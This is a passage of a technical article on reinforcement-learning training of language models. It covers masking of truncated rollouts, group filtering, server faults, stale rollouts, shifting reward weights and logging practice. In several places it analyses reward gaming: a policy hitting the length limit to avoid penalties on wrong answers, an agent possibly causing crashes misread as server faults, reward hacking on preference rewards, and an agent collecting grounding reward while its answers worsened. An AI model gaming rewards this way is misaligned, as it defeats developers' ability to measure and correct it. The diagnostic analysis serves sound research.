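An extra penalty of 1 on D lowers the group's mean by 0.25, so every other rollout's advantage rises by 0.25. C's advantage becomes slightly positive although its answer is wrong. The fixed and soft penalties match only because no rollout finished between 600 and 1,000 tokens. A response that finished at 800 tokens would lose 0.5 under the soft penalty and nothing under the fixed one.

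### Two meanings of masking

The methods in the last two rows of the table are both called masking. Dropping D before computing the baseline raises the group's mean from 0.125 to 0.453, so B's advantage falls from clearly positive to nearly zero, although B itself has not changed. If the code masks D only in the loss, D's low score still counts towards the baseline. The other three advantages then stay as they were, and they sum to 0.985 instead of zero.

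The two versions also differ in how strongly they teach the policy to finish. Write $q$ for the probability that a response hits the limit, and $\mu_F$ and $\mu_T$ for the average rewards of finished and cut-off responses. With a large group and no division by the standard deviation, the expected updates follow

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Scored:}\quad & (1-q)\,\nabla\mu_F + q\,\nabla\mu_T - (\mu_F-\mu_T)\,\nabla q \\
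\text{Masked in the loss:}\quad & (1-q)\,\nabla\mu_F - q\,(\mu_F-\mu_T)\,\nabla q \\
\text{Dropped:}\quad & (1-q)\,\nabla\mu_F
\end{aligned}$$

The terms with $\nabla q$ create the pressure to finish. Masking truncated rollouts in the loss keeps only a fraction $q$ of that pressure, and dropping them removes it entirely. In the example, finished rollouts average 1.313 more than D and a quarter of the group hit the limit, so masking reduces the pressure from 1.313 to 0.328, and this shrinks further as fewer rollouts are cut off.

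Both versions also let the policy avoid a penalty by not finishing. C finishes with a wrong answer and gets a negative advantage, while D doesn't finish and gets none. On problems it usually gets wrong, a policy can therefore do better by running into the limit than by answering. In the formula for dropping, $\mu_F$ rises if more answers are right, but also if rollouts that would have ended in wrong answers don't finish.

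### Experiments on cut-off responses

*DAPO* gives the best-known numbers. ByteDance's researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. They started from plain GRPO with a penalty for truncated responses, then added one technique at a time. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem.

| Added technique | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Masking cut-off responses in the loss | 36 |
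| Higher upper clipping bound | 38 |
| Soft length penalty | 41 |
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Masking added 6 points here, but it was the first addition to a weak baseline, and a different order could have divided the 20 points differently. It's also unclear whether the mask stayed on when the soft penalty was added, because the final published algorithm has no masking step. If the mask stayed on, the penalty could affect only responses that finished in the last 4,096 tokens. If it was removed, the 3-point gain measures the effect of replacing the mask with the penalty.

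*VL Norm* (2025) treats masking and the soft penalty as alternatives. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the number game Countdown with DAPO's other techniques, adding masking, the soft penalty or neither. Masking produced the longest responses and the soft penalty the shortest, and neither improved performance. The paper suggests that responses grew under masking because running over the limit was no longer penalized, which fits the derivation above.

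Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found the same effect on length in coding models. They compared no masking, full masking and a conditional version that zeroes a response's advantage only if four things hold: it hit the length limit, it isn't known to be wrong, its last 128 tokens don't repeat the 128 before them, and a random draw selects it. Responses grew faster with more masking, and masking 30% of the eligible ones produced growth comparable to masking all of them. With more masking, performance also reached an early peak sooner, but the peak was lower and the responses became less varied. Full masking ended in a rapid decline, while the conditional version was the most stable.

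In their headline results, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 23.3% on the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark with their method and 20.4% with DAPO. Their method also changes the sampling temperature, so these results don't isolate the effect of masking. Results across the experiments are more consistent for length than for accuracy. A run that masks cut-off responses will probably produce longer responses, whatever length terms its reward includes.

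Cut-offs can also make it hard to tell which behaviour a reward discouraged. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) studies where reasoning models get their habit of writing "wait". In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to use a marker word, and about half of its responses hit a 3,072-token limit. If reinforcement learning then removed the word, it might only have been removing long responses. The researchers therefore raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, which reduced cut-offs to 23.3%, and counted the word in finished responses. After 400 steps its rate had fallen to 0.0003 times the starting value, and the result was the same across all responses, so training had penalized the word itself.

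### Groups with no reward differences

*DAPO*'s dynamic sampling discards every group in which all responses are correct or all are wrong, and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is discarded with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, Gholipour and colleagues calculate this as about 43% at 90% accuracy and 66% at 95%, so the filter discards more groups as the model improves.

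Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain in the table, 8 points in *DAPO*, and *VL Norm* attributes a rise from 0.847 to 0.913 on Countdown to it. Comparing results per update somewhat favours dynamic sampling in both papers, because it needs extra rollouts to fill each batch. However, *DAPO* also reports that its baseline reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling.

Gholipour and colleagues warn that filtering prompts changes the training distribution, and therefore the objective, unless the code corrects for it. This is true of methods that predict which prompts to skip before sampling any responses. Dynamic sampling can have a milder effect. If correctness is the only reward and the loss has no KL term, the discarded groups have zero advantages and would have contributed nothing to the gradient. Removing them makes the expected update larger without changing its direction.

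That exception disappears once the reward has a second term. A filter on correctness removes the all-correct version of the four-rollout group, while a filter on the total reward keeps it, so its differences in length, KL and format still train the model. *DAPO* filters on correctness, so its soft length penalty, like FrogNano's, never acts on a group in which every answer is right.

Published descriptions can leave it unclear whether a filter uses correctness or total reward. *Magistral* describes the groups it removes as entirely correct or entirely wrong, but its formula keeps any group in which two rewards differ, even if every answer is correct. In *PyVision-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that process images with code, an all-correct group has zero advantage only if its responses also made the same number of tool calls. With a linear penalty per token, the total rewards in a group are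 so rarely identical that a filter on the total would remove almost nothing.

When the loss includes a KL penalty, that penalty applies even to groups with zero advantage. Filtering out these groups therefore also removes the direct penalty on policy drift for their prompts.

The order in which the code removes cut-off responses and filters groups also matters. Suppose correctness is the only reward, and a group has three correct responses and one that scores 0 because it hit the length limit. If the code drops the cut-off response first, the group becomes all-correct and the filter discards it. If the filter runs first and the code then masks the cut-off response in the loss, the three correct responses each keep an advantage of 0.25 (before any division by the standard deviation), with no negative advantage to balance them.

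Choosing individual rollouts by their rewards is a stronger intervention. Gholipour and colleagues describe PODS, a method that trains on the subset of responses with the greatest reward variance. If it kept two of the four rollouts in the example, it would train on A and D and discard B and C. This may be a good use of computing time, but according to the survey, the remaining sample no longer represents what the policy writes.

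Filtering also changes the reward curve if the code computes the average afterwards. Suppose 40% of groups are all correct, 20% are all wrong and the other 40% average 0.5. The mean correctness reward is 0.6 before filtering and 0.5 after, because only the mixed groups remain. Later in the run, 70% of groups might be all correct and 5% all wrong, while the other 25% still average 0.5. Accuracy has then risen from 60% to 82.5%, but the filtered mean is still 0.5.

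Permanently removing prompts carries a further risk, because nobody will notice if the model later forgets how to solve them. It can also remove useful training data. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate everyday apps by writing code. The model scored 79.5 on their benchmark when the training set included the hardest tasks and 73.5 when it didn't, in one run each.

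### Timeouts, tool errors and server faults

An agent's rollout can fail because the agent wrote an infinite loop or because a server crashed. With a yes-or-no reward, both look like a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues therefore score failures caused by the agent as 0 and drop those caused by the server before computing the baseline, so that false failures don't affect the other rollouts' advantages.

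The rule depends on the server correctly identifying the cause. If the agent causes a crash and the server records it as a server fault, the agent avoids a failing score. A policy could in principle learn to cause such crashes on tasks it was about to fail. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't log how many rollouts they dropped, so they can't estimate the selection effect. They report that runs with comparable recipes stalled near 47 on the benchmark before the environment was stabilized and reached 73 to 74 afterwards. That gap is larger than the effect of any single training-method change they tested, though it also includes the benefit of no longer losing valid rollouts.

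The same researchers used a different rule for a software-repair agent. A crash, a timeout, a missing patch or a patch that wouldn't apply earned −0.2, while a patch that failed its tests earned 0. This favors submitting a testable patch before time runs out, even if it's wrong.

False failures do particular damage under dynamic sampling. Suppose a server fault hits 1% of rollouts at random and the code scores them as wrong. About 15% of groups of sixteen that would have been all correct then contain a fault, so the filter keeps them. With the earlier mix of 40% all-correct, 20% all-wrong and 40% mixed groups, about 13% of the surviving groups would have survived only because of a fault. In a group with one fault, GRPO gives the faulty rollout an advantage of −3.87 and the others 0.26, so it would most strongly discourage a response that should have been scored as correct.

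Fault rates can be much higher than 1%. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that timeouts invalidated about 6–7% of a coding agent's rollouts before engineers fixed an overloaded disk. The engineers had first blamed their training crashes on the algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it.

In an extreme case from *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other agents, one agent built a training set of 72 rollouts, 26 of which were cancelled trials with a reward of zero. The resulting model solved 9 software tasks, compared with 33 for the untrained model. The false zeros can't account for the whole drop, because the run had other serious faults, such as training text that omitted the tools' outputs.

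A time limit can also cut off more rollouts as training proceeds. In the same benchmark's development tests, which had a 600-second limit, the untrained model never timed out, but most trained versions timed out between 4 and 22 times because they worked for longer. A rule that removes timed-out rollouts could therefore remove few at the start of a run and many by the end.

Occasional errors that the agent can see seem less harmful. In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), tool calls failed at random during training and returned an error message. The paper concludes that agents can tolerate occasional failures, but a 10% failure rate slowed convergence and made training clearly less stable. The agent could read the message and respond to it, which isn't possible when a fault silently corrupts the score.

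Some systems try to recover the rollout after a failure instead. *Belayer* (2026) describes returning both the conversation and the environment to an earlier point at which they agree. If this works, the code doesn't have to record a false zero or leave the rollout out.

### Stale rollouts

Many systems generate rollouts while training continues, so a rollout may come from a policy several updates old by the time the trainer uses it. Dropping the stalest rollouts keeps the data fresh but tends to remove long responses, because they take longer to generate. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) excludes systems with timeouts or maximum-delay rules from its analysis because such rules can favour short responses.

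Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found signs that a staleness filter can also raise the logged reward. Late in training, a run that dropped rollouts by age alone had a higher training reward than a run that used only fresh ones. In a separate test with a fixed policy, prompts with lower accuracy tended to have staler rollouts. Li, Ling and colleagues suggest that the filter was removing harder problems, so part of the higher reward may have come from easier data. This is plausible but not settled, because the two observations come from different set-ups and a better policy would also raise the reward. Comparing the accuracy of dropped and kept rollouts in the same run would test the explanation directly.

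Their own filter separates policy updates made while a response is being written from those made while it waits in a queue. Updates during the wait always count in full toward the response's age. Updates during writing count for less if the newer policy still gives the early part of the response similar probabilities, so a long response isn't dropped merely for taking a long time. Mistral's engineers avoided the problem differently for Magistral. When new weights arrive, the system continues unfinished responses under them and discards nothing.

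### What to log

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Finish reason for every rollout | Telling apart a normal ending, a token or turn limit, a timeout, a server fault and a cancellation |
| Token, turn and time limits in force | Seeing whether cut-offs changed because the policy did or because someone moved the limit |
| Treatment applied, and whether it came before or after the baseline | Recomputing the advantages of the other rollouts in the group |
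| Result of any random draw | Reproducing rules like the conditional masking of Li, Huang and colleagues |
| Counts before and after each filter, in the order the filters ran | Finding which filter moved the reward curve |
| Components of the discarded rollouts | Checking whether a filter removed long, hard or badly formatted responses |

The counts matter because masks can remove much of the data without visible harm. *CARM* (2026) tests rules that mask whole responses. One rule excluded an average of 54.5% of responses during the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, which still scored 19.6 points higher on AIME problems than the baseline run. In such a run, the average reward over all generated responses comes mostly from responses that never trained the model.

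Keeping the components of discarded rollouts usually requires only extra storage, because the code has already computed them. A rollout removed before scoring has no components, so its log entry should hold the prompt, the partial response and its length. A researcher can score it later, or at least check whether the removed rollouts mainly had long responses or hard problems.

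## Attributing behaviour when weights change during training

During a training run, developers often raise or lower reward weights, shrink token budgets, reset the reference policy or add prompts, either on a schedule or because a logged metric looks wrong. Any of these changes can move the logged reward even if the policy stays the same. A component can also affect the finished model's behaviour even if its weight fell to zero long before training ended.

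### What changes during a run

Some developers set the weights in advance. *ToolSample* (2025), on training models to call software tools, splits the reward into four components and changes their weights twice:

| Stage | Format | Tool name | Parameter names | Parameter values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A perfect call earns 4 in every stage. A response that gets only the format right earns 2.5 in the first stage and 0.5 in the other two, so the reward curve of a policy that had learned only the format would drop by 2 when the second stage begins.

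*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two auxiliary reward terms whose weights shrink to zero over the run, so that the final policy optimizes task success alone. Moonshot AI used them to train a model to divide tasks among subagents. One term rewards the model for starting subagents, and the other for subtasks that the subagents finish. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) interprets the two terms as temporary scaffolds, and notes that the public material lacks the detail needed to reproduce the training.

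In other runs the weight stays fixed but the target changes. Hammoud and colleagues lowered the target of their triangular length reward from 256 tokens to 87 during training. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on grade-school problems from GSM8K, solved 86.2% of that benchmark, compared with 82.7% for a model trained with a target of 87 throughout. Both used just under 90 tokens per answer. When trained on the harder MATH500 problems, the model with the shrinking target reached 43.4% accuracy with 137 tokens per answer, while the model with the fixed target reached 38.8% with 179.

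*ToolRL* (2025) raises the target length for reasoning from 512 to 1,024 tokens during training. This lengthened the reasoning but didn't improve performance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.5% on a tool-calling benchmark with the rising target, 33.2% with a fixed target and 46.2% with no length reward.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's account of a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, describes a penalty introduced late in training. In Run 3, the researchers added instruction-following prompts and kept training until responses suddenly got longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. In Run 4, they began penalizing responses that didn't terminate properly, and length fell modestly.

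A penalty can also switch on and off during training. Kimi K2.5's report describes Toggle, which enforces a token budget for a set number of iterations, lifts it for the same number, and repeats. While the budget is in force, a correct response that exceeds it gets no reward, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, Toggle cut output tokens by 25–30% with little loss of performance.

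Some algorithms set the weights automatically, as an adaptive KL controller does with β. The video-reasoning method of Li and colleagues calculates new weights for every group from the correlations between components. If two components are perfectly correlated within a group and a third is uncorrelated with them, the first two together get half the weight and the third gets the other half. Two prompts in the same batch can therefore have different weights.

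Learned reward models can also be introduced late in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero and its successor, describes a final stage of 1,700 steps in which general prompts and preference-based rewards appeared only in the last 400. The researchers had found that longer training on the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preferences, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Because the new prompts and rewards were introduced together, we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

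Different reward models' scores have no common unit, so replacing one model with another can shift the reward curve even when the responses stay the same. If the old model gives a batch an average of 1.2 and the new one gives it 0.4, the curve drops by 0.8. Scoring one batch with both models at the switch shows the size of the shift.

### Resetting the reference policy

DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times in the run. NVIDIA's researchers replaced theirs when validation scores fell or stopped improving, because they had seen the KL term increasingly dominate the loss.

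A reset returns the measured KL to zero. In the four-rollout example, where the mean KL is 10 and β is 0.02, this would raise the average reward by 0.20 without changing the responses. The policy can then drift again from its new starting point.

In the earlier summary example, with a reward of 1 and a β of 0.72, each stretch of training multiplies the reference policy's odds of a summary by four.

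| | Responses with a summary | KL from current reference | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| End of first stretch | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Just after the reset | 80% | 0 | 0.19 |
| End of second stretch | 94% | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The KL chart would show less drift in the second stretch than in the first, even though the distance from the original model more than doubled. Adding the two peaks gives 0.27, which also understates the total drift. Measuring total drift requires logging each response's probability under the original model.

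The final policy is the one that a β of 0.36 would have produced without a reset. Repeated resets therefore weaken the penalty relative to the original model, even though β never changes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this equivalence by keeping the original reference and dividing β by two in the second stretch of training, by three in the third, and so on. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near responses that the reward model scored reliably in the previous stretch, which lowering β alone does not ensure.

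Some recipes update the reference model continuously. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) cites one that uses a moving average of the policy's weights. KL still measures only recent drift, but its chart has no sudden drops to show that the reference has changed.

### Separating weight from behaviour

When a component's weight changes, its weighted contribution can move because of the weight or because of the policy. An exact identity separates the two:

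$$\Delta(w\,r) = \bar{w}\,\Delta r + \bar{r}\,\Delta w$$

Here $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{r}$ are each the average of their values before and after the change. Suppose the weight on a length penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while its mean raw value improves from −0.6 to −0.3.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Mean raw value | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Weighted contribution | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
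| Part due to behaviour | | | 0.35 × 0.3 = +0.105 |
| Part due to the weight | | | −0.45 × 0.3 = −0.135 |

The policy halved its raw penalty, but the higher weight made the contribution slightly worse. A chart of the contribution would therefore make it look as though responses had become longer.

The averages split the overlap between the two changes evenly by convention. A log with values for every step allows a better calculation. If the weight jumped while the raw value was still −0.6, the jump alone lowered the reward by 0.18, and the later improvement in the raw value raised it by 0.15 at the new weight. Applying the identity between each pair of neighbouring steps and adding up the results gives these figures automatically.

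The "part due to behaviour" measures how much the behaviour changed but doesn't show why. The heavier penalty may well have caused the shorter responses, or it may have had little effect, like the moderate weight cuts that Liu and colleagues tried.

The identity also assumes that a raw value means the same thing before and after the weights change. This fails if the length target changes too. Under Hammoud and colleagues' reward, an 87-token answer earns 34% of the maximum when the target is 256 tokens and all of it when the target is 87. That rise would appear in the identity as a change in behaviour. Changing the prompt mix has a similar effect. If the raw length penalty averages −0.2 on easy prompts and −0.8 on hard ones, raising the share of hard prompts from 50% to 75% lowers the overall average from −0.50 to −0.65.

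The table lists how each kind of change affects the training log when the policy stays the same, and which quantity shows whether the policy has changed.

| Change | Effect on the log | Better quantity to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Higher weight | Larger contribution | Raw value |
| New length target | Different raw value | Response length |
| New reward model | Shifted or rescaled score | One model's scores for old and new responses |
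| Reset reference policy | KL of zero | KL from the original model |
| New prompt mix | Different average for every component | Averages on prompts used both before and after |
| Higher length limit | Fewer cut-off responses, and often more correct ones | Results with the old limit applied to both |

When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, response length and performance both jumped. Part of an immediate jump like this can occur before the policy has learned anything new, because the higher limit allows responses that the old one would have cut off.

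### Why early terms outlast their weights

Adding up each component's contributions over the whole run doesn't identify the cause of a behaviour, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples. A component that makes a behaviour common early in training changes which behaviours the other components can reinforce later.

Suppose a model uses a search tool in 1% of its responses. It answers correctly 60% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. A group of eight rollouts has a 92% chance of containing no tool use, so in most groups we can't compare responses with and without the tool. If $p$ is the probability of using the tool and $\Delta$ is the difference in average reward between responses with and without it, the expected gradient on the tool's log odds is $p(1-p)\,\Delta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.01 when $p$ is 1% and 0.25 when it is 50%.

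The table shows two runs that both reward correctness with a weight of 1 and follow the expected gradient with a step size of 1. One run also adds a bonus of 1 for using the tool, but only for the first 90 updates.

| Update | Tool use with early bonus | Tool use without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 97% | 2.4% |

The two rewards are identical for the last 210 updates, but the policies end up very different. In the run with the bonus, the bonus makes up only about 3% of the total reward. Summing variance shares instead would attribute more to the bonus for the first 90 updates and nothing for the rest. The run without the bonus would reach 50% tool use after about 540 updates, so in this example the bonus determines how soon the habit appears and, if training stops at 300 updates, whether it appears at all.

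In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in a real model. They trained it to zoom, rotate and draw on images. The first stage rewarded accurate tool use and correct format. The second rewarded only correct answers and format, yet the model typically kept calling tools at increasing rates. When they trained for answer accuracy from the start, the model preferred to reason in text. It also often reverted to text when they combined the tool and accuracy rewards in one stage, so the order of the rewards mattered as well as their presence.

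The tool rewards are probably not the only cause, because the first stage's prompts also told the model to use the tools, and its training data differed somewhat from the second stage's. Still, an auditor who looked only at the final reward would find no term that explains why this model zooms in on images.

Hammoud and colleagues tested order more cleanly, because they varied only the path between the same two budgets. Each run lasted 600 steps and lowered the budget from 256 tokens to 87, in one, three or seven drops.

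| Drops | Steps at 87 tokens | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 178 | 86.8% | 336 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 150 | 89 | 86.2% | 201 | 37.4% |
| 7 | 75 | 103 | 84.7% | 132 | 38.4% |

The run with a single drop spent the longest at the tight budget but still produced the longest answers. This may be because a response longer than twice the target gets no length reward. After a sudden drop to a target of 87 tokens, shortening an answer from 256 tokens to 200 therefore gains nothing. In the run with three drops, the target first falls to 179, where an answer of 256 tokens still gets 57% of the maximum and each token removed increases the reward. If this explanation is right, the length term in the single-drop run stopped rewarding small reductions in many responses once the target reached its tightest level.

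### Rollouts scored under old weights

In asynchronous training, a weight change can reach the policy several updates after the log records it, because the rollouts in an update may have been scored earlier. Suppose the length weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 at update 100 and scored rollouts wait in a queue for four updates. Updates 100 to 103 then still use rewards computed with the old weight. If the dashboard multiplies raw values by the current weight, it overstates the length contribution in those updates by a factor of 2.5.

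This lag is milder when training alternates between sampling and updating. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and used them for 16 updates. If the code scored them all at the start, changing the reward weights after the first update would have no effect on the next 15.

The reference policy can also be out of date. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the code usually computes the reference policy's log probabilities when it assesses the rollouts, then reuses them during training. If the reference is reset in between, the update still penalizes drift from the old one. DeepSeek's reset interval of 400 steps is exactly 25 sampling rounds, so its resets could fall between rounds and avoid this problem.

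The worst case is a weight change partway through scoring a group of rollouts. Suppose four rollouts are equally good and all have a raw length value of −0.6. If two are scored with the old weight and two with the new one, their length contributions are −0.12 and −0.30. GRPO then assigns advantages of 1 to the first pair and −1 to the second, and trains on a difference caused only by the weight change. Scoring each group with one set of weights prevents this. Storing those weights with each rollout, along with the update that trained on the rollout, lets an auditor identify where in training the change took effect.

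### Finding the cause, from cheap to expensive

The easiest remedy is to log every change as a dated event, with the old value, the new value and the reason. Researchers can then see which changes came shortly before a shift in behaviour and rule out those that came after it, but they can't separate the effects of changes made together. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trains search agents to work within a limited number of searches, removes a reasoning scaffold, changes how the code samples budgets and introduces an adaptive weight on efficiency, all at one phase boundary. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference policy and applies a KL penalty at the same late point in training. Removing both lowered performance substantially, so it's unclear whether either alone would have been enough.

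The reason for a change matters because developers often intervene when a run is going badly. For example, NVIDIA's researchers reset the reference policy after validation scores fell or stalled. Scores that dip partly by chance tend to recover anyway, so an improvement after a reset is weak evidence that the reset caused it.

With little extra effort, an auditor can split the run into stretches with constant weights and analyse each one separately. Within a stretch, any change in a contribution comes from the raw value, and variance shares describe a single reward. Toggle is especially informative because it switches the same rule on and off many times. If responses shorten in each budget phase and lengthen in each free phase, the budget is almost certainly responsible. A single switch is much weaker evidence, because the policy might already have been changing. Splitting also can't show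 what carried over from earlier stretches, and it doesn't work when a weight changes at every step, because there are no constant stretches to compare.

Rescoring saved rollouts under one fixed set of weights puts the whole run on the same scale. For the length penalty above, a fixed weight of 0.2 gives contributions of −0.12 and −0.06, while a fixed weight of 0.5 gives −0.30 and −0.15. Both show the improvement that the original chart hid. If only weights changed, the logged raw values are enough. If a target or a reward model changed, the auditor needs the responses themselves, and a new reward model may take considerable computing time. (Rescoring from incomplete records raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

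Rescoring can also show how a different weight would have altered one update. In the four-rollout example, the correct but untidy B scores 0.58 more than the wrong but shorter C. Raising the length penalty narrows this gap, but C overtakes B only when the penalty exceeds 3.4 per 1,000 tokens, almost seven times its actual value. An auditor could therefore rule out a modest increase in the penalty as the reason for favouring C over B in that group. Rescoring is of little use beyond the next update, because a policy trained under other weights would have written different responses.

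The remedy that takes the most compute is to restart from a checkpoint saved just before the change and continue without it. This is the only one of the four that directly tests what the change caused. *Scaling Up RL* comes close to such a test. When NVIDIA's researchers extended Run 1, its scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. Run 2 kept the same settings but reset both the reference policy and the optimizer state, and its validation scores kept improving. Because both were reset at once, the comparison can't separate their effects. A third branch that reset only the optimizer state would have made that possible.

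How much training must be repeated depends on when the change happened. For DeepSeek-R1, a branch that added the general prompts without the preference rewards would need only the last 400 steps. Testing an early tool bonus requires repeating almost the entire run. Either way, each branch needs several random seeds, and the answer applies only to that change at that point. For example, the policy rarely uses the tool at update 10 but already uses it half the time at update 90, so removing the tool bonus at these two points would start from different behaviour.

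## What to record during training

A training log should first include the fields that nobody can recreate later. These include scores from a judge model, which can't be rerun if its provider withdraws it, and the reason a response stopped, because a half-finished response doesn't show whether a token limit or a server fault cut it off. Other fields, such as the result of a format check, can be recreated years later if the responses and the scoring code survive. They are worth adding where they are easy to record or help to catch errors.

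### Every rollout

| Field | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, group, and the update that trained on the rollout | Indispensable | The text doesn't show which rollouts shared a baseline |
| Response, as token IDs | Indispensable | Sampling again gives a different response |
| Raw value from a learned or remote grader | Indispensable | The grader may change, or give another score next time |
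| Raw value from a rule-based check | Rebuildable | The response, the solution and the exact code are enough |
| Weight of each component | Indispensable if it varies within a step | Otherwise the schedule is enough |
| Gate outcomes, overrides, and checks that never ran | Mostly rebuildable | Raw values and code are enough, except for random draws |
| Total reward | Rebuildable, but log it | The residual test needs an independent copy |
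| Advantage | Rebuildable, but log it | It shows whether the code normalized as expected |
| Length | Rebuildable | The token IDs give it |
| Finish reason | Indispensable | Different failures leave similar text |
| Summed KL | Indispensable | The policy that wrote the response is usually gone |
| Policy version | Indispensable | Rollouts in one update can come from different policies |
| Grader version | Indispensable | The same grader name can cover several versions |
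| Text that each grader saw | Indispensable | Graders often see only part of a response, or extra material |

Recomputing the summed KL after training requires only the tokens, the reference policy and the policy from that step, but that policy often hasn't been saved, even when the reference policy has. According to Hugging Face, TRL's PPO trainer saves a checkpoint every 500 steps by default, so a 1,000-step run would keep about two of its 1,000 policies.

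If a grader's input is one continuous part of a response, the log only needs its start and end positions. If the input also includes a rubric, a reference answer or retrieved pages, the log should store that material in full once and refer to it by a hash, a short string computed from the text. The hash can verify a copy of the text, but the text can't be recovered from it. The log should also include a judge model's written output, since the code that parses it may have extracted the wrong number.

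For rollout A in the four-rollout example, the record could look like this, with invented identifiers and with the raw length in thousands of tokens:

```json
{
  "prompt": 17, "group": 2203, "update": 100, "policy_version": 99,
  "finish_reason": "end_of_sequence", "tokens": 200, "kl_sum": 4.0,
  "components": {
    "correctness": {"raw": 1.0, "weight": 1.0, "grader": "match-v3", "saw": [180, 200]},
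    "format":      {"raw": 1.0, "weight": 0.2, "grader": "tags-v1", "saw": [0, 200]},
    "length":      {"raw": 0.2, "weight": -0.5},
    "kl":          {"raw": 4.0, "weight": -0.02}
  },
  "total": 1.02, "advantage": 1.28
}
```

### Every step and every run

Some quantities belong to a whole batch, so they need one entry per step.

| Field | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| β that multiplied this batch's KL | Indispensable under a controller | Errors in a replay build up |
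| Running means and standard deviations used for normalization | Indispensable | They depend on every earlier batch |
| Rollouts before and after each filter | Indispensable, unless the log keeps discarded rollouts | Survivors don't show what the filter removed |
| Share of tokens clipped, by sign of the advantage | Indispensable | It depends on the policy partway through the update |
| Length targets and current reference policy | Rebuildable | The list of schedule events gives them |
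| Variance share of each component | Rebuildable | The rollout records give it, but a live chart can show one term taking over |

The run record holds everything that applies to the whole run, plus a dated list of exceptions. Almost all of it is essential, and apart from the code it fits in a few kilobytes.

| Part of the run | What to record |
|---|---|
| Code | Commit, uncommitted changes, library versions |
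| Reward | Source code of every grader, and the formula that combines them |
| Loss | Aggregation rule, which tokens the divisor counts, how the code normalizes advantages |
| KL | Estimator, placement, starting β, controller settings, numerical precision |
| Models | Hashes of the starting policy, reference policy, reward models, tokenizer and chat template |
| Prompts | Dataset version, selection rules, full system prompts |
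| Events | Every weight change, reset and restart, with the old value, new value and reason |

The log needs these entries even if it names the algorithm, because someone can change an algorithm's settings and keep its name. For example, OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, added FlashREINFORCE in September 2026 and describes it as a combination of an advantage estimator, a KL-based limit computed from the sampling engine's probabilities, and a rule for averaging the loss. Any of the three can change without a change of name. FlashREINFORCE also draws only one rollout per prompt, so there is no group in which to compute a variance share. In that case, the log has to record which rollouts the code compared with one another.

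The record should also include the settings the code actually used, which may differ from the ones requested. Verma describes a run planned for NVFP4, a four-bit number format. The software couldn't use that format on the available GPUs, so the run used a different four-bit format, NF4, but kept "nvfp4" in its label. Verma also found that computing a near-zero KL in 32-bit precision instead of 64-bit changed it enough to reverse a decision that depended on it.

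### One practitioner's log

Verma recommends logging one line per rollout and saving a manifest, a short file of settings, with every checkpoint. Each line contains the full response, the total reward and its components, the tool calls, flags for truncation and parsing errors, and the versions of the reward code and the parser. The manifest contains the aggregation rule, the KL penalty's placement, estimator and coefficient, whether the code divides advantages by the standard deviation, the random seeds, and hashes of the tokenizer and chat template.

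This would have been enough to show Verma's agent collecting reward for grounding while its answers got worse. It would be less useful for working out what determined each update, because the rollout line has no field for component weights, advantages or summed KL, and the manifest has one KL coefficient with no place to record later changes. To save space, the rollout line also stores a digest of each tool's output. A digest may show a reader roughly what a search returned, but a grader that compares an answer with the retrieved passages needs their full text.

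If the volume of data is too high, Verma suggests logging every evaluation rollout but only a sample of training rollouts. The sample should consist of whole groups, because nobody can recompute a baseline from part of a group. If the code keeps each rollout independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of logging all of a group of 16 is one in 10¹⁶.

### The residual test

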